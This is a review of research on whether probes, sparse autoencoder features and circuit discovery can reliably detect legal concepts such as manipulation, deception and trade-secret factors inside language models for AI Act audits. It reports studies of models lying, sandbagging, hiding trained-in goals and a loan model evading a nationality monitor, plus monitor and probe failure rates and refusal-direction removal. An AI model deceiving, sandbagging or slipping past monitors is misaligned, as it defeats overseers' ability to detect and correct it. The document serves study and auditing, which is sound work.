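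A classifier that used no language model did about as well as the probes, also with an AUC close to perfect. It counted single words and pairs of adjacent words, giving rarer ones more weight. Repeated wording in the passages may explain this result. Three of the four published passages illustrating "no security measures" mention a shared drive "with no access controls". The probes may have detected the legal idea, the phrases that usually express it, or both. Zhang and Ashley acknowledge that the experiment cannot distinguish these possibilities. They propose using passages that change the legal facts but keep the wording, for example by having someone other than the plaintiff take the security measures.

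### "Could be" and "was"

Two of the factors are easy to confuse. One applies if the information could be learned by reverse engineering (taking a product apart to see how it works), and the other applies if the defendant actually learned it that way. In Qwen3-1.7B, feature 20148 in layer 7 was the best single feature for both factors. It detected actual reverse engineering with an AUC of 0.951.

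Such a score is possible even if the feature cannot tell the two factors apart. The test set has about 135 passages per factor, so "could be" passages make up only about 3.5% of the roughly 3,800 negative examples for "was". A detector that ranked those at random and everything else perfectly would still have an AUC of

1 − 0.035 × 0.5 ≈ 0.98.

Averaging over many easy negatives hides a complete failure on the one distinction a lawyer would care about. In ontology matching, this feature would probably be correctly labeled "broader than" both factors, but a one-to-one search records two separate matches.

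The full probes must do better on this pair, because an AUC of at least 0.998 is possible only if they rank a "was" passage above a "could be" passage at least 94% of the time. The other two models also had separate best features for the two factors. The activations therefore contained the information, and the problem came from reducing it to one feature in one model. For the manipulation ban, the equivalent mistake would be using a feature that responds both when a model describes how to pressure a customer and when it actually pressures one. An auditor should test such neighbouring concepts against each other and report the result separately from the overall AUC.

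Zhang and Ashley did not switch off any features, so they do not know whether the models' legal answers depend on them. In *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning*, Onami, Ma and colleagues (2026) switched off neurons (single units inside the model), but studied whole tasks instead of single concepts. They scored each neuron by *h*ᵢ × ∂*P*/∂*h*ᵢ, which estimates how much the probability *P* of the right answer would fall without it, and set the top-scoring 0.5% to zero. In Qwen3-14B, this reduced accuracy on a US case-law test from 70.8% to 0.2%, while switching off the same number of random neurons left it at 71.0%.

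The neurons clearly matter, but not necessarily for law. The test is multiple choice, so a model that had lost only its legal knowledge could still guess correctly some of the time. An accuracy of 0.2% suggests that the damaged model had mostly stopped giving usable answers. In both Qwen3 models, removing the top neurons for one task also ruined nearly all the others, including mathematics and translation. In Gemma-3-12B, the damage was mostly limited to the task the neurons were chosen for. But in GPT-OSS-20B, switching off random neurons raised accuracy on five of the seven tasks, so something other than a lack of knowledge must have held down its original scores. Onami and colleagues show that researchers can find neurons a model needs for an exam, but not that they can find the ones it needs for a single concept such as "disclosed in negotiations".

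### Matching ontologies through features

The factor study had thousands of labelled passages. In *Disentangling concept semantics via multilingual averaging in Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Reilly, Jiménez-Ruiz and Weyde (2025) tested whether sparse autoencoder (SAE) features could match two ontologies without labelled passages. They took the conference ontologies from the OAEI contest, with 867 classes and 174 reference links, and turned each class into a short text. For "Author", one version reads "Author is a SuperClassOf Presenter and hasRelatedPaper Paper". They ran the texts through Gemma 2 2B, recorded which SAE features were active for each class, and compared these lists of features for every pair of classes by cosine similarity.

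If the features captured meaning, linked classes should have had more similar lists than unlinked ones, but in English their lists were barely more similar. The researchers suspected that grammar and spelling were obscuring similarities in meaning, so they translated the texts into French and Chinese, kept only the features active in both English and the translation, and averaged their strengths. The table shows the correlation between similarity and the reference alignment, averaged over layers, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

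| Text | English only | English and French | English and Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short summary | 0.09 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Longer description | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.35 |

These correlations are hard to compare with other studies' results, but they can be roughly converted to AUC because the researchers used equal numbers of linked and unlinked pairs. If the similarity scores for the two groups follow bell curves of equal width, a correlation of 0.09 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.55, and 0.39 to about 0.73. Averaging across languages thus improved the scores from barely better than chance to weakly predictive. Matching in practice would be much harder, since only 174 of about 95,000 pairs are linked.

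The surviving features' labels don't help explain the matches. For "Author", three features remained after averaging the English and Chinese versions of the longer text. Their automatic labels refer to the fragment "Sant", numerical outputs, and the letter "N" in indexed sequences. Either the labels are wrong or the features have little to do with authorship. O'Reilly and colleagues concede that the labels don't intuitively match the meaning of the class. An auditor relying on the labels would have no reason to connect these features with authors.

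Part of the weakness probably lies in how they compared the features. Yang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching*, multiply the strength of each feature *f* by

log(*N* / (1 + *n*_f)),

where *N* is the number of concepts and *n*_f the number that activate the feature. If the result is negative, they use zero. BERTMap weights fragments of names in much the same way. A feature that responds to every concept then counts for nothing, and a rare one counts for a lot. They tested the method on two OAEI tasks, among others, using Gemma-2-9B. The score is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the correct answer, so a system that always put it first would score 1.

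| Method | Chinese to English conference terms | Mouse to human anatomy |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing the text directly | 0.230 | 0.734 |
| Plain activations | 0.650 | 0.812 |
| Plain activations, main shared direction removed | 0.760 | 0.864 |
| SAE features, unweighted | 0.404 | 0.801 |
| SAE features, weighted by rarity | 0.754 | 0.886 |

With the weights, features did better than plain activations on every task, but without them they did worse on both tasks and in 15 of the study's 18 comparisons. A much simpler correction to the plain activations worked equally well for the Chinese terms. It subtracts the activations' average and removes the main direction they share.

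Using features lets a reviewer see what a match is based on. Yang and colleagues split each similarity score into the contributions of single features. When their method paired the class "trainstation" in one database with "RailwayStation" in another, two features, for railways and stations, contributed 93% of the score. This breakdown explains the match better than a confidence score alone, and a reviewer could use it to reject a match based on punctuation.

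The matchers in these results still depend on names, because the language model reads the names and descriptions of both concepts. The activations provide a common basis for comparing two human vocabularies. The score also covers only concepts that have a counterpart. An auditor does not know in advance whether a model represents a legal concept at all, and a ranking gives a top match even when it does not.

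### Comparing whole hierarchies

A law often depends on how its categories relate to one another, and a model might recognise each category but relate them differently. Schwalbe and colleagues extracted hierarchies of grouped classes from 13 models that process both images and text, using sets of 10 to 1,000 classes. They compared each hierarchy with three general ontologies, SUMO, OpenCyc and Yago.

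For each group in the hierarchy, they find the lowest concept in the reference ontology that covers all the members. A link from a group to one of its subgroups scores min(1, 2/δ), where δ is the number of steps between their two concepts in the ontology. The link scores 0 if no path leads down from one concept to the other. A link that skips one level still scores 1, and a link that spans four steps scores 0.5. The models' average link scores were between 0.86 and 0.89 against SUMO and OpenCyc and between 0.77 and 0.79 against Yago.

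These high scores come from a lenient measure. It scores a group by its members and ignores the name the researchers' program gave the group. For example, one model produced a group of bird and deer, which the program misleadingly named "avifaunal". The measure would treat this group as whatever broader class of animals covers both, so the name would not lower the score. Almost any group has some common ancestor, and even an odd group can score well.

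Other measurements were less encouraging. The researchers classified pictures by starting at the top of the hierarchy and choosing the closest branch at each step. With 10 classes, this kept 94% of the accuracy of choosing a class directly, but with 1,000 classes it kept only 26%. The extracted hierarchy therefore poorly described how the models classified pictures when there were many classes. Each model also produced different hierarchies from pictures of the classes and from their descriptions. On a scale where 0 means identical, the two differed by 0.56 to 0.65 on average, while two random hierarchies of 1,000 classes differ by about 0.54. The hierarchy an auditor finds therefore depends on which kind of input they use.

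Schwalbe and colleagues also report a trade-off between a model's accuracy and how human-like its hierarchy is. The correlation between accuracy and agreement was −0.46 for SUMO, −0.22 for OpenCyc and −0.30 for Yago. But these figures pool very different sets of classes, and differences between the sets could produce much of the correlation. Agreement with SUMO was about 0.98 for bird species described in text, where accuracy was only 4%, and about 0.80 for ten everyday classes, where accuracy exceeded 80%. Among the 13 models, the most accurate also agreed best with SUMO and Yago, so an auditor has little reason to distrust a model's categories because it is accurate. The researchers also tried reshaping activations to fit a chosen hierarchy, which is more a way to change a model than to read it.

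### Categories in a model's mistakes

In *Abstraction Alignment*, Boggust, Bang and colleagues (2025) compare a model with a human hierarchy of concepts using only the model's outputs. "Alignment" in the title means agreement between the two, not a set of correspondences. They assume that a model confuses things it treats as similar. They assign its output probabilities to the lowest level of the hierarchy and add them to get the probability of each higher-level concept, so the probability of "flower" is the sum for poppy, rose, tulip, orchid and sunflower.

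The main measure is how much the model's uncertainty falls one level up in the hierarchy of human categories. Uncertainty is measured as entropy, −Σ*v* log *v*, where the *v* are the probabilities at one level. Suppose a model gives three classes probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, which have an entropy of 0.95. If all three are kinds of tree, "tree" gets a probability of 1 and the entropy falls to 0. If they are an elephant, a mushroom and a lamp, each belongs to a different category and the entropy stays at 0.95. The initial uncertainty is the same in both cases, but the human categories account for it only in the first.

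The method was tested on an image classifier with 100 classes and 67.7% accuracy. On pictures of babies, boys, girls, men and women, grouping those five classes as "people" removed 74% of the model's uncertainty, so the model behaved as if it had that category. Most of its mistakes were less orderly, and in half of them it spread its probability over at least four unrelated categories.

Some disagreements were reasonable. The model confused sharks with whales and dolphins, which look much like sharks in pictures 32 pixels wide. The human hierarchy separates them because sharks are fish. Boggust and colleagues suggest letting the user decide whether to collect better data or adopt a hierarchy based on appearance. Regulation allows less freedom, since a company cannot redraw a legal category just because its model has trouble distinguishing what falls inside it.

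The method cannot show where a model stores a category, or whether it stores it at all. It also reveals little when the model is confident and correct, because there is no confusion to analyse. Its biggest limitation for legal concepts is that it needs outputs that someone can place in the hierarchy. That is easy for an image classifier, or for a language model that fills in one missing word, such as an occupation. A chatbot has no output called "manipulation", so someone would first have to sort its replies into legal categories, which requires the same labels as training a probe.

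## Whether a detector tracks the concept or something that travels with it

A probe can score well on held-out conversations without detecting manipulation. Researchers usually set aside part of one labelled collection for testing, so the test examples share the incidental patterns of the training examples. If most of the manipulative conversations in a collection are about loans, and few of the others are, a probe that only detects loans will still score well.

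Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues describe an extreme case in *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*. They trained detectors on embeddings of honest and deceptive text and used them to look for sandbagging, deliberately doing badly on a test. The detectors caught 89% of cases when the texts came from a mix of models, but only 2% when the honest and deceptive texts came from the same model, because they had learned to recognise which model wrote a text. The persuasion probe that scored "Have a nice day!" as persuasion had a milder form of the same error. Researchers have several tests for such errors, but each misses some.

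### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much of a probe's score comes from the probe itself. They trained probes to read parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For comparison, they gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random and kept that tag wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising words. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on parts of speech minus its accuracy on the random tags.

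| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The 1,000-unit probe's 97.3% is weak evidence about ELMo, because the same probe learned a random code almost as well.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is too unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the ideal control probe memorises each word's tag. More recent controls test for a particular shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning would help it answer correctly without that reasoning. Early activations help more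 often, so a probe could succeed by recognising position alone. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations at the same position. The real probes scored a higher AUC than these controls, by an average of 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

A control task for a manipulation probe could give each conversation topic a random label. This would test whether the probe can memorise topics, but not whether the training set is misleading. If friendliness accompanies persuasion in the examples, a probe that detects friendliness can still be highly selective, because friendliness predicts the real labels but not the random ones.

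### Comparison with the text alone

Comparing a probe with a classifier that sees only the text can show that the probe adds nothing. In the trade-secret study, word counts did about as well as probes, and Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, found a case where the text did better. They asked small models to write logical conclusions and trained probes to predict which conclusions were correct. On the 4-billion-parameter model, ten features of the visible answer, including its length and format, gave an AUC of 0.947, compared with 0.818 for the probe. The models' errors were mostly fragments and half-finished conclusions, which a reader could see without access to activations.

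Poor labels had hidden this. When Villuri and colleagues used a keyword rule to decide which answers were correct, the probe (0.856) nearly matched the text features (0.870). But the rule depended on wording, so anything that represented wording could predict its labels. Annotators who mark manipulation by looking for listed phrases would create the same problem.

A probe can also be compared with a baseline that uses information about the question. In *Knowing Without Naming* (2026), probes predicted which questions a model would get wrong with an AUC of 0.58 to 0.72. The average failure rate of five other models on the same question was a much better predictor, with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.93. The probes may therefore have detected little beyond the difficulty of the question.

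When a baseline that reads only the text performs as well as a probe, the probe might still track the right concept, since the text and the activations can both contain evidence of it. But in that case, an auditor who has the transcript gains nothing from the probe.

### Changing the fact and keeping the words

Contrast pairs can separate a concept from its usual wording. In a second experiment, Villuri and colleagues asked Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half were invalid because of a single edit. Some of these edits only rearranged the words, such as swapping "application" and "module" in a sentence about which one builds and which one passes its tests.

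The model answered "yes" every time, but a probe on its activations separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.964 on forms of argument absent from the training set. Scoring conclusions by their word overlap with the premises gave an AUC of only 0.759. The probe still reached 0.897 on 73 invalid conclusions that used almost exactly the same words as the valid ones.

The researchers then removed the premises, without which nobody can judge validity. The probe's AUC fell only to 0.817, which means that much of its score came from how plausible a conclusion sounded by itself. For edits that swapped two roles in a sentence, however, the AUC fell from 0.915 to 0.592, so on those pairs the probe depended on the premises, as a detector of validity should.

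Zhang and Ashley proposed similar pairs for trade-secret law. For the manipulation ban, a pair could use the same sentence, "Only two rooms are left at this price", but give the chatbot hotel booking data that shows two rooms left in one version and forty in the other. A detector of urgent wording would identify the deceptive version no better than chance. Such pairs work only for facts that someone can put into the model's input, which excludes the user's eventual decision and any harm.

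### New domains

A detector may work only on material like its training examples. Servedio et al. (2025) warn that many studies of truthfulness in activations used unrealistic synthetic datasets, and that this makes their detectors less reliable on text a model writes itself.

A direction calculated from one kind of question can work poorly on another. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) used fifty science questions to calculate a direction, the average difference between a small model's activations for right and wrong answers. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most natural continuation of a passage, choosing answers by this direction was 11.0 to 26.7 points less accurate than choosing by the model's own probabilities. Most directions calculated from different kinds of question were nearly perpendicular to each other, so "correct" seems to have no single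 counterpart in these models.

Even within one domain, a detector may track something that correlates with truth rather than truth itself. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, report that activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge about a subject. False answers that draw on such knowledge have activations that largely overlap with those of true answers, while other false answers have distinct activations. If most false answers in a test set did not draw on this knowledge, a detector that tracks recall would appear to track truth.

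The same problem affects deception, which has many forms. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) trained probes for 16 types of deception on Gemma 2 9B. The probe for a given type was among the three best at detecting it in only 8 cases. Many probes scored well on evasion, hoaxes and forgery, which suggests that they share a general signal of deceptive intent. Article 5 also covers several techniques, so an auditor should leave some of them out of the training data and report how well the probe detects each one.

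### Changing the activations

An auditor has to change an internal state to show that it affects what a model writes. If *v* is the detector's direction, scaled to length 1, the auditor can strengthen it by replacing the activation vector *h* with *h* + α*v*, or remove it by replacing *h* with *h* − (*v·h*)*v*. The auditor then runs the rest of the model and compares the outputs.

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) reports that removing one direction in 13 open chat models largely stopped them from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Deception has been harder to control. In *The Secret Agenda* (2025), researchers adjusted more than 100 SAE features automatically labelled as related to deception while models played a game that rewarded lying, and the models still lied. The labels may have been wrong, or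 the behaviour may have depended on computations spread across many features.

If intervening on *v* changes the output, that does not prove that *v* represents the intended concept. When Onami and colleagues switched off neurons to ruin a model's performance on a law exam, they also ruined its performance in mathematics, so an intervention needs a comparison with random directions and a check on unrelated abilities. A detector can still be useful if intervening on its direction doesn't change the output, since the direction can be a reliable by-product of deception without causing it. But an auditor could not then cite that direction as a cause of what the model wrote.

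### Labels for deception

Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reported the best-known results on deception in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025). It trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B and tested them in new situations, including ones where the model conceals insider trading or deliberately underperforms on a safety evaluation. The AUC was between 0.96 and 0.999. At a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chats, the probes caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses.

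Later results were less consistent. *AgentDecept* (2026) describes a probe for falsification by AI agents that had an AUC of 0.979 but caught only 56.8% of cases when it flagged 2% of neutral turns, and 18.9% when it flagged 1%. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) cites another team's finding that Apollo-style probes perform poorly on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

These scores also depend on people labelling deception correctly. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai (who had worked on Apollo's probes) and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers lack examples they can label with confidence. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system tries to cause a false belief to achieve something, and give three reasons why it is hard to recognise.

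- **Reflexes can look like strategy.** A model trained to assess loan applications learned to describe applicants of some nationalities more critically, which got past a monitor that penalised any mention of nationality. It might have been hiding its reasons, or it might simply have acquired a habit.
- **Models play roles.** Researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro that it was a Secret Service agent guarding a facility and had to answer the President's questions about a breach. Gemini lied, but it also described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as though it were writing fiction.
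- **Prompts can change what a model treats as true.** When a prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, it usually kept to this identity even under questioning. Labelling its answers as lies assumes that it still "believed" it was Gemini.

Smith and colleagues consider five workarounds and find none sufficient. Annotators can, for example, label a response as deceptive when the model's written reasoning states an intent to deceive, but they will then mark all unspoken deception as honest. Researchers can also train a model to hold a false belief, but they still have to check that the training worked. Cooney and colleagues found that many existing test models did not hold the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about, which makes both good and bad detection scores hard to interpret.

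The first difficulty matters less under the Commission's reading of the AI Act, which does not require human intent. A regulator may not need to know whether the loan model had a plan if its summaries objectively aimed to mislead. But the regulator would still have to tell misleading a user from writing fiction the user asked for.

### Sparse autoencoder features against probes

SAE training needs no labels, so researchers hoped that features would reveal concepts more directly than probes, but several comparisons in 2025 were disappointing. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), Apollo also tested detectors built from SAE features, but logistic regression, the ordinary kind of probe, worked best. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni and colleagues compared the two approaches on 113 classification datasets. They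 included conditions that should have favoured SAEs, such as scarce data and wrong labels, but found that SAEs had no consistent advantage over simpler methods. Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that ordinary probes were better at recognising harmful requests in new datasets, and made SAE research a lower priority.

In all these comparisons, the researchers already had a concept and labelled examples, as an auditor enforcing the manipulation ban would. SAEs may still help with the different task of finding concepts nobody thought to label.

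### Do activations contain more than the output?

Researchers who say that models "know more than they say" often compare the information in a model's activations with what the model writes. In *Structured but Silent* (2026), probes on Llama 3.1 8B classified the abilities a query required, getting all three parts of the classification right for 94.0% of queries. The model's own answers were fully right for 68.0% when it was asked directly and given four examples. *Revealing economic facts* (2025) reports that a linear model trained on activations from a few dozen labelled cases often estimated economic statistics more accurately than the language model's text did.

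But a model's output also includes the probabilities it assigns to possible answers, which the final text doesn't show. Villuri and colleagues compared all three on their logic task.

| Measure | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the written answer | 50.0% | 84.8% |
| AUC of the gap between "yes" and "no" scores | 0.887 | 0.980 |
| AUC of a probe on the activations | 0.964 | 0.989 |

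The smaller model scored "yes" above "no" every time, but by a wider margin for valid conclusions. Moving the threshold for answering "yes" raised its accuracy from 50% to 81% without using its activations. Most of the apparently hidden knowledge was therefore already in the output probabilities.

*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (October 2026) supports this. Adding activations to information from the output when predicting errors raised AUC by 0.002 on one task and 0.029 on the other for a Qwen model, and by 0.004 and 0.060 for a Llama model. Armstrong and colleagues report much larger gains over output probabilities, up to 32 points of accuracy on factual questions, but they scored each candidate answer without showing the model the alternatives, which probably understates what the output could reveal. When the model wrote its own answers, using the activations to choose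 among them slightly lowered accuracy, from 36.0% to 35.3%.

The benefit of using activations probably depends on the concept. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that activations improved predictions of correctness by at most about three percentage points over features of the prompt. It points out that correctness is a relation between an answer and the world, which a model need not represent, while refusing is a decision the model makes. By the same reasoning, activations are more likely to reveal a chatbot's aim of pressuring a customer than the harm that follows.

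### What is true and what a person would believe

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) presents a deeper problem with human labels. In its example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault, and people check camera footage to see whether it is still there. The AI's internal model may include things the footage does not show, such as a thief who has put a picture in front of the camera. Researchers use cases that people have labelled to train a "reporter" that reads the AI's activations and answers whether the diamond is there.

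Two very different reporters could fit those labels. One gives *T*(*x*), the answer according to the AI's internal model, and the other gives *H*(*x*), the answer a person would give after watching the footage. Since people supplied the labels, the second reporter always matches them, while the first disagrees with them whenever *T*(*x*) ≠ *H*(*x*). If nobody was fooled in the training cases, both reporters score perfectly and no held-out set of the same kind can separate them. If people were sometimes fooled, training favours the reporter that repeats their mistakes.

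This is a form of ontology identification, since the reporter has to translate the AI's concepts into human ones. The same problem applies to probes for manipulation, because annotators label what looks manipulative to them, and the most skilful manipulation may look like good advice.

One reply is that *T* should be easier to learn because the AI has already computed it. That may be true while the AI's concepts resemble ours. If they differ greatly, the translation could be complicated, whereas a language model has already been trained extensively to predict what people will say. Researchers can also use cases where they know more than the annotators, such as the hotel that really has forty rooms. This helps with every trick researchers can construct, but doesn't guarantee anything about tricks they haven't thought of. A more modest proposal is to let the reporter answer "unclear" outside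 familiar cases, although it would have to detect which cases are unfamiliar.

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, provide some of the best evidence for optimism that a probe can track falsehood itself. They trained probes mainly on conversations whose text shows that a statement is false, then tested them where the text doesn't show whether the statement is true. Two versions of a model denied having the same hidden goal, which only one of them had. A probe that tracked only what a reader would believe should score both denials the same, but a probe separated them with an AUC of 0.995.

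The result has limits. Across eight models with hidden goals, the probe's AUC ranged from 0.63 to 0.997. The researchers also tried a simpler measure, asking each model whether it had answered truthfully and comparing the probabilities of its possible replies. This did about as well as the probe, with a median AUC of 0.913 compared with 0.908. People had deliberately trained the hidden goals into all eight models, so the experiment does not cover facts that people cannot check. The probes are meant to detect statements that a model treats as false, but a chatbot can also manipulate someone with true statements.

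### Should auditors have access to the internals?

Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors need more than the ability to send a model questions. With access to its weights and activations, they can search more efficiently for inputs that cause harmful behaviour, retrain the model to expose hidden abilities, and study its internal workings. Only the last depends on interpreting activations, so the weaknesses of probes undermine only part of the argument.

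In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) question whether behavioural tests alone can find a backdoor, a harmful behaviour that appears only after a secret trigger. They also acknowledge that prompting and further training often control models better than interpretability methods do. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which access to a model's internals gave an AI auditing agent no measurable advantage.

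Their own results are more favourable. They gave AI agents ordinary tasks, some with a hidden harmful task added, and compared probes with text monitors, which are language models that read a record of the agents' actions. On one set of tasks, the best probe had an AUC of 0.987, against 0.977 for the strongest text monitor. With false alarms limited to 1%, a probe on the largest Qwen model flagged more of the steps after the hidden task began than a text monitor did, by 25 to 28 percentage points, at a fraction of the cost. But the text monitors did not see the agents' reasoning, and might have done better with it.

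Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that the company runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text. The team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

A monitor can be useful at an error rate that would be unacceptable in a legal finding. On the identical denials, Hollinsworth and colleagues' probe caught 94% of the lies and flagged 3% of the honest answers. If 100 of 10,000 conversations contained a lie, a monitor with those rates would catch 94 and raise 297 false alarms. A company could have staff review all 391 flagged conversations, but a regulator who treated each flag as proof would be wrong in about three-quarters of cases.

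## Whether two analysts reach the same mapping

A regulator who doubts a company's concept mapping can ask a second analyst to repeat the work. If both analysts use accepted methods on the same model but reach contradictory conclusions, neither is worth much as evidence. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured how often this could happen with circuit discovery, which finds the parts of a model that produce a particular behaviour.

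### Circuit discovery

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and the connections between them. GPT-2 small, the old and very small language model that Mahale used, has 156 components and 32,491 connections. The behaviour was a simple kind of sentence completion. For example, the model should complete "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave a drink to" with "Anna".

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, explain how analysts score a connection *e*. They run the model on a sentence *x* and on an altered version *x′*, perhaps with other names. Then they run it on *x* again, but make *e* carry the value it had for *x′*. The score is

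*S*(*e*) = *Y*(*x*, with *e* from *x′*) − *Y*(*x*),

where *Y* could measure how strongly the model prefers "Anna" to "Tom". A large drop suggests that the connection matters. Analysts average the scores over many sentences and keep the highest-scoring connections as the circuit. Exact scores take too long to compute for most models, so analysts usually approximate them.

### One behaviour, 15,840 settings

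Every step involves a choice, and Mahale varied seven of them: how to score connections, what to replace a connection's normal value with, how to alter the sentence, how to measure success, where to set the cut-off, how to word the prompts, and which random sample of prompts to use. All the options came from published software, and Mahale fixed the analysis plan before the main run. One scoring option crashed, which left 15,840 combinations. In 8,279 of them no circuit met the cut-off, so the results cover the other 7,561.

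A fixed program turned each circuit into the kind of statement that Annex IV of the AI Act requires in technical documentation. In the main version, the statement gives the layers where most of the circuit lies (early, middle or late) and describes the circuit as sparse, moderate or distributed. All nine possible statements occurred.

The flip rate is the chance that two randomly chosen settings produce different statements:

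*F* = 1 − Σ *n*_c(*n*_c − 1) / [*N*(*N* − 1)],

where *n*_c is the number of settings that produce statement *c*, and *N* is the total. If six of ten analysts say "early" and four say "late", *F* is 1 − (30 + 12)/90, or 0.53. With nine statements, it cannot go much above 89%.

| What Mahale held fixed | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.2% |
| Random sample of prompts | 73.1% |
| Replacement for a connection's value | 70.1% |
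| Measure of success | 59.4% |
| Circuit size, with size also left out of the statement | 27.1% |

The measure of success was the most influential of the seven choices, but analysts who used the same measure were still more likely to disagree than agree. A simpler statement, meant for a person affected by a decision, had only two possible versions and differed in 39.5% of pairs.

The two most common statements in the main version were "early layers, distributed" (41.1%) and "late layers, sparse" (28.5%). These can be compatible, although Mahale calls them contradictory, because a circuit of ten connections near the model's output could be part of a circuit of 10,000 that lies mostly in the early layers. The last row of the table is therefore the fairest test, since it compares only the locations of circuits of equal size.

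That 27.1% averages two very different groups of circuits. In a nearly identical analysis, circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 connections always produced the same statement, probably because a circuit that large includes almost every component. Among circuits with up to 2,000 connections, the published figures imply a flip rate of about 45%.

The circuits found by circuit discovery were more consistent than random circuits of the same size, with a flip rate of 27.5% compared with 42.3%. Without the control for size, random circuits looked more consistent, but only because the large ones all produced the same statement.

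The circuits Mahale compared were not interchangeable, so the choice between them matters. The median pair shared only 4% of its connections. Circuits with different connections could still do the same job, so Mahale checked whether they succeeded on the same sentences. They agreed about 60% of the time, almost exactly what chance would produce given their accuracy (a Cohen's kappa of 0.015).

### When a statement is stable enough to file

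Mahale proposes that regulators let a company file a statement if the most common one accounts for at least 1 − α of the defensible settings, where α is the disagreement the regulator will tolerate. Mahale calls such a statement filable. The most common statement accounted for 41.1% of the settings, below the 95%, 90% and 80% required at tolerances of 5%, 10% and 20%.

The rule is useful because a regulator can apply it without deciding which setting is correct. But an 80% share allows a flip rate of 32% to 36%, depending on how the other 20% divides, so the loosest tolerance would accept statements on which about a third of pairs disagree. Vague statements also pass more easily. "The system processes its input in several layers" would have a share of 100% but be of no use to the regulator. Before applying the rule, a regulator would have to decide how specific a statement must be.

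Mahale's figures come from one small model and one task, and a planned repeat on a second model, Pythia-160m, had not yet been run. The figures also give every combination of settings equal weight. Analysts tend to copy each other's defaults, so two of them would probably agree more often than you would expect from the flip rate, though they could also make the same mistake.

### More than one perfect explanation

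Better tools might not remove the disagreement, because several explanations can fit a model equally well. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network could do this by checking for "*A* or *B*, but not both", or for "*A* without *B*, or *B* without *A*", which always give the same answer but use different intermediate steps.

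The network had two hidden layers of three units each, so the researchers could test every circuit in it. They found 85 circuits that reproduced its behaviour perfectly, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each. They also started from two candidate procedures, looked for each inside the network, and found that both fitted perfectly in several places.

Larger networks had more explanations, with the median rising from 38 for networks with two units per layer to 910,000 for those with five. Networks trained on several tasks at once had fewer, although the decline levelled off after four tasks. It is unclear how many explanations a language model would have, because it is much larger and trained on far more tasks, and nobody can list all its circuits.

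Méloux and colleagues discuss the possibility that an explanation is good enough if it predicts a model's behaviour and helps people control it, even if other explanations exist. That standard is reasonable for a company's internal monitor but less convincing for a document meant to show a regulator how a system reaches its decisions, since two companies could describe identical systems differently and both pass every test.

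Some disagreement comes from using too few examples. In their work on statistical estimation, Méloux and colleagues repeatedly resampled the example sentences and searched for the circuit again each time. On average, 56% of the connections that appeared in either of two circuits appeared in both. Circuits varied more in Llama-3.2-1B than in GPT-2 small, so they may be even less stable in larger models. The researchers tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if this overlap exceeds 80% across at least 100 resamples.

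*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) calls for shared auditing guidelines. It cites two peer-reviewed papers that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism. A third paper later found both partly right, but their methods differed too much for a direct comparison. Lan and colleagues want a public platform where researchers can post replications, failed experiments and criticism at any time, and where guidelines develop from whatever proves useful. Their early examples of guidelines include running a method on a randomised model, where it should find nothing, and repeating it with different sets of prompts. They warn against treating a list of such checks as proof of quality. If guidelines standardised every setting, analysts would agree, but their answer could still be wrong.

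### After the model changes

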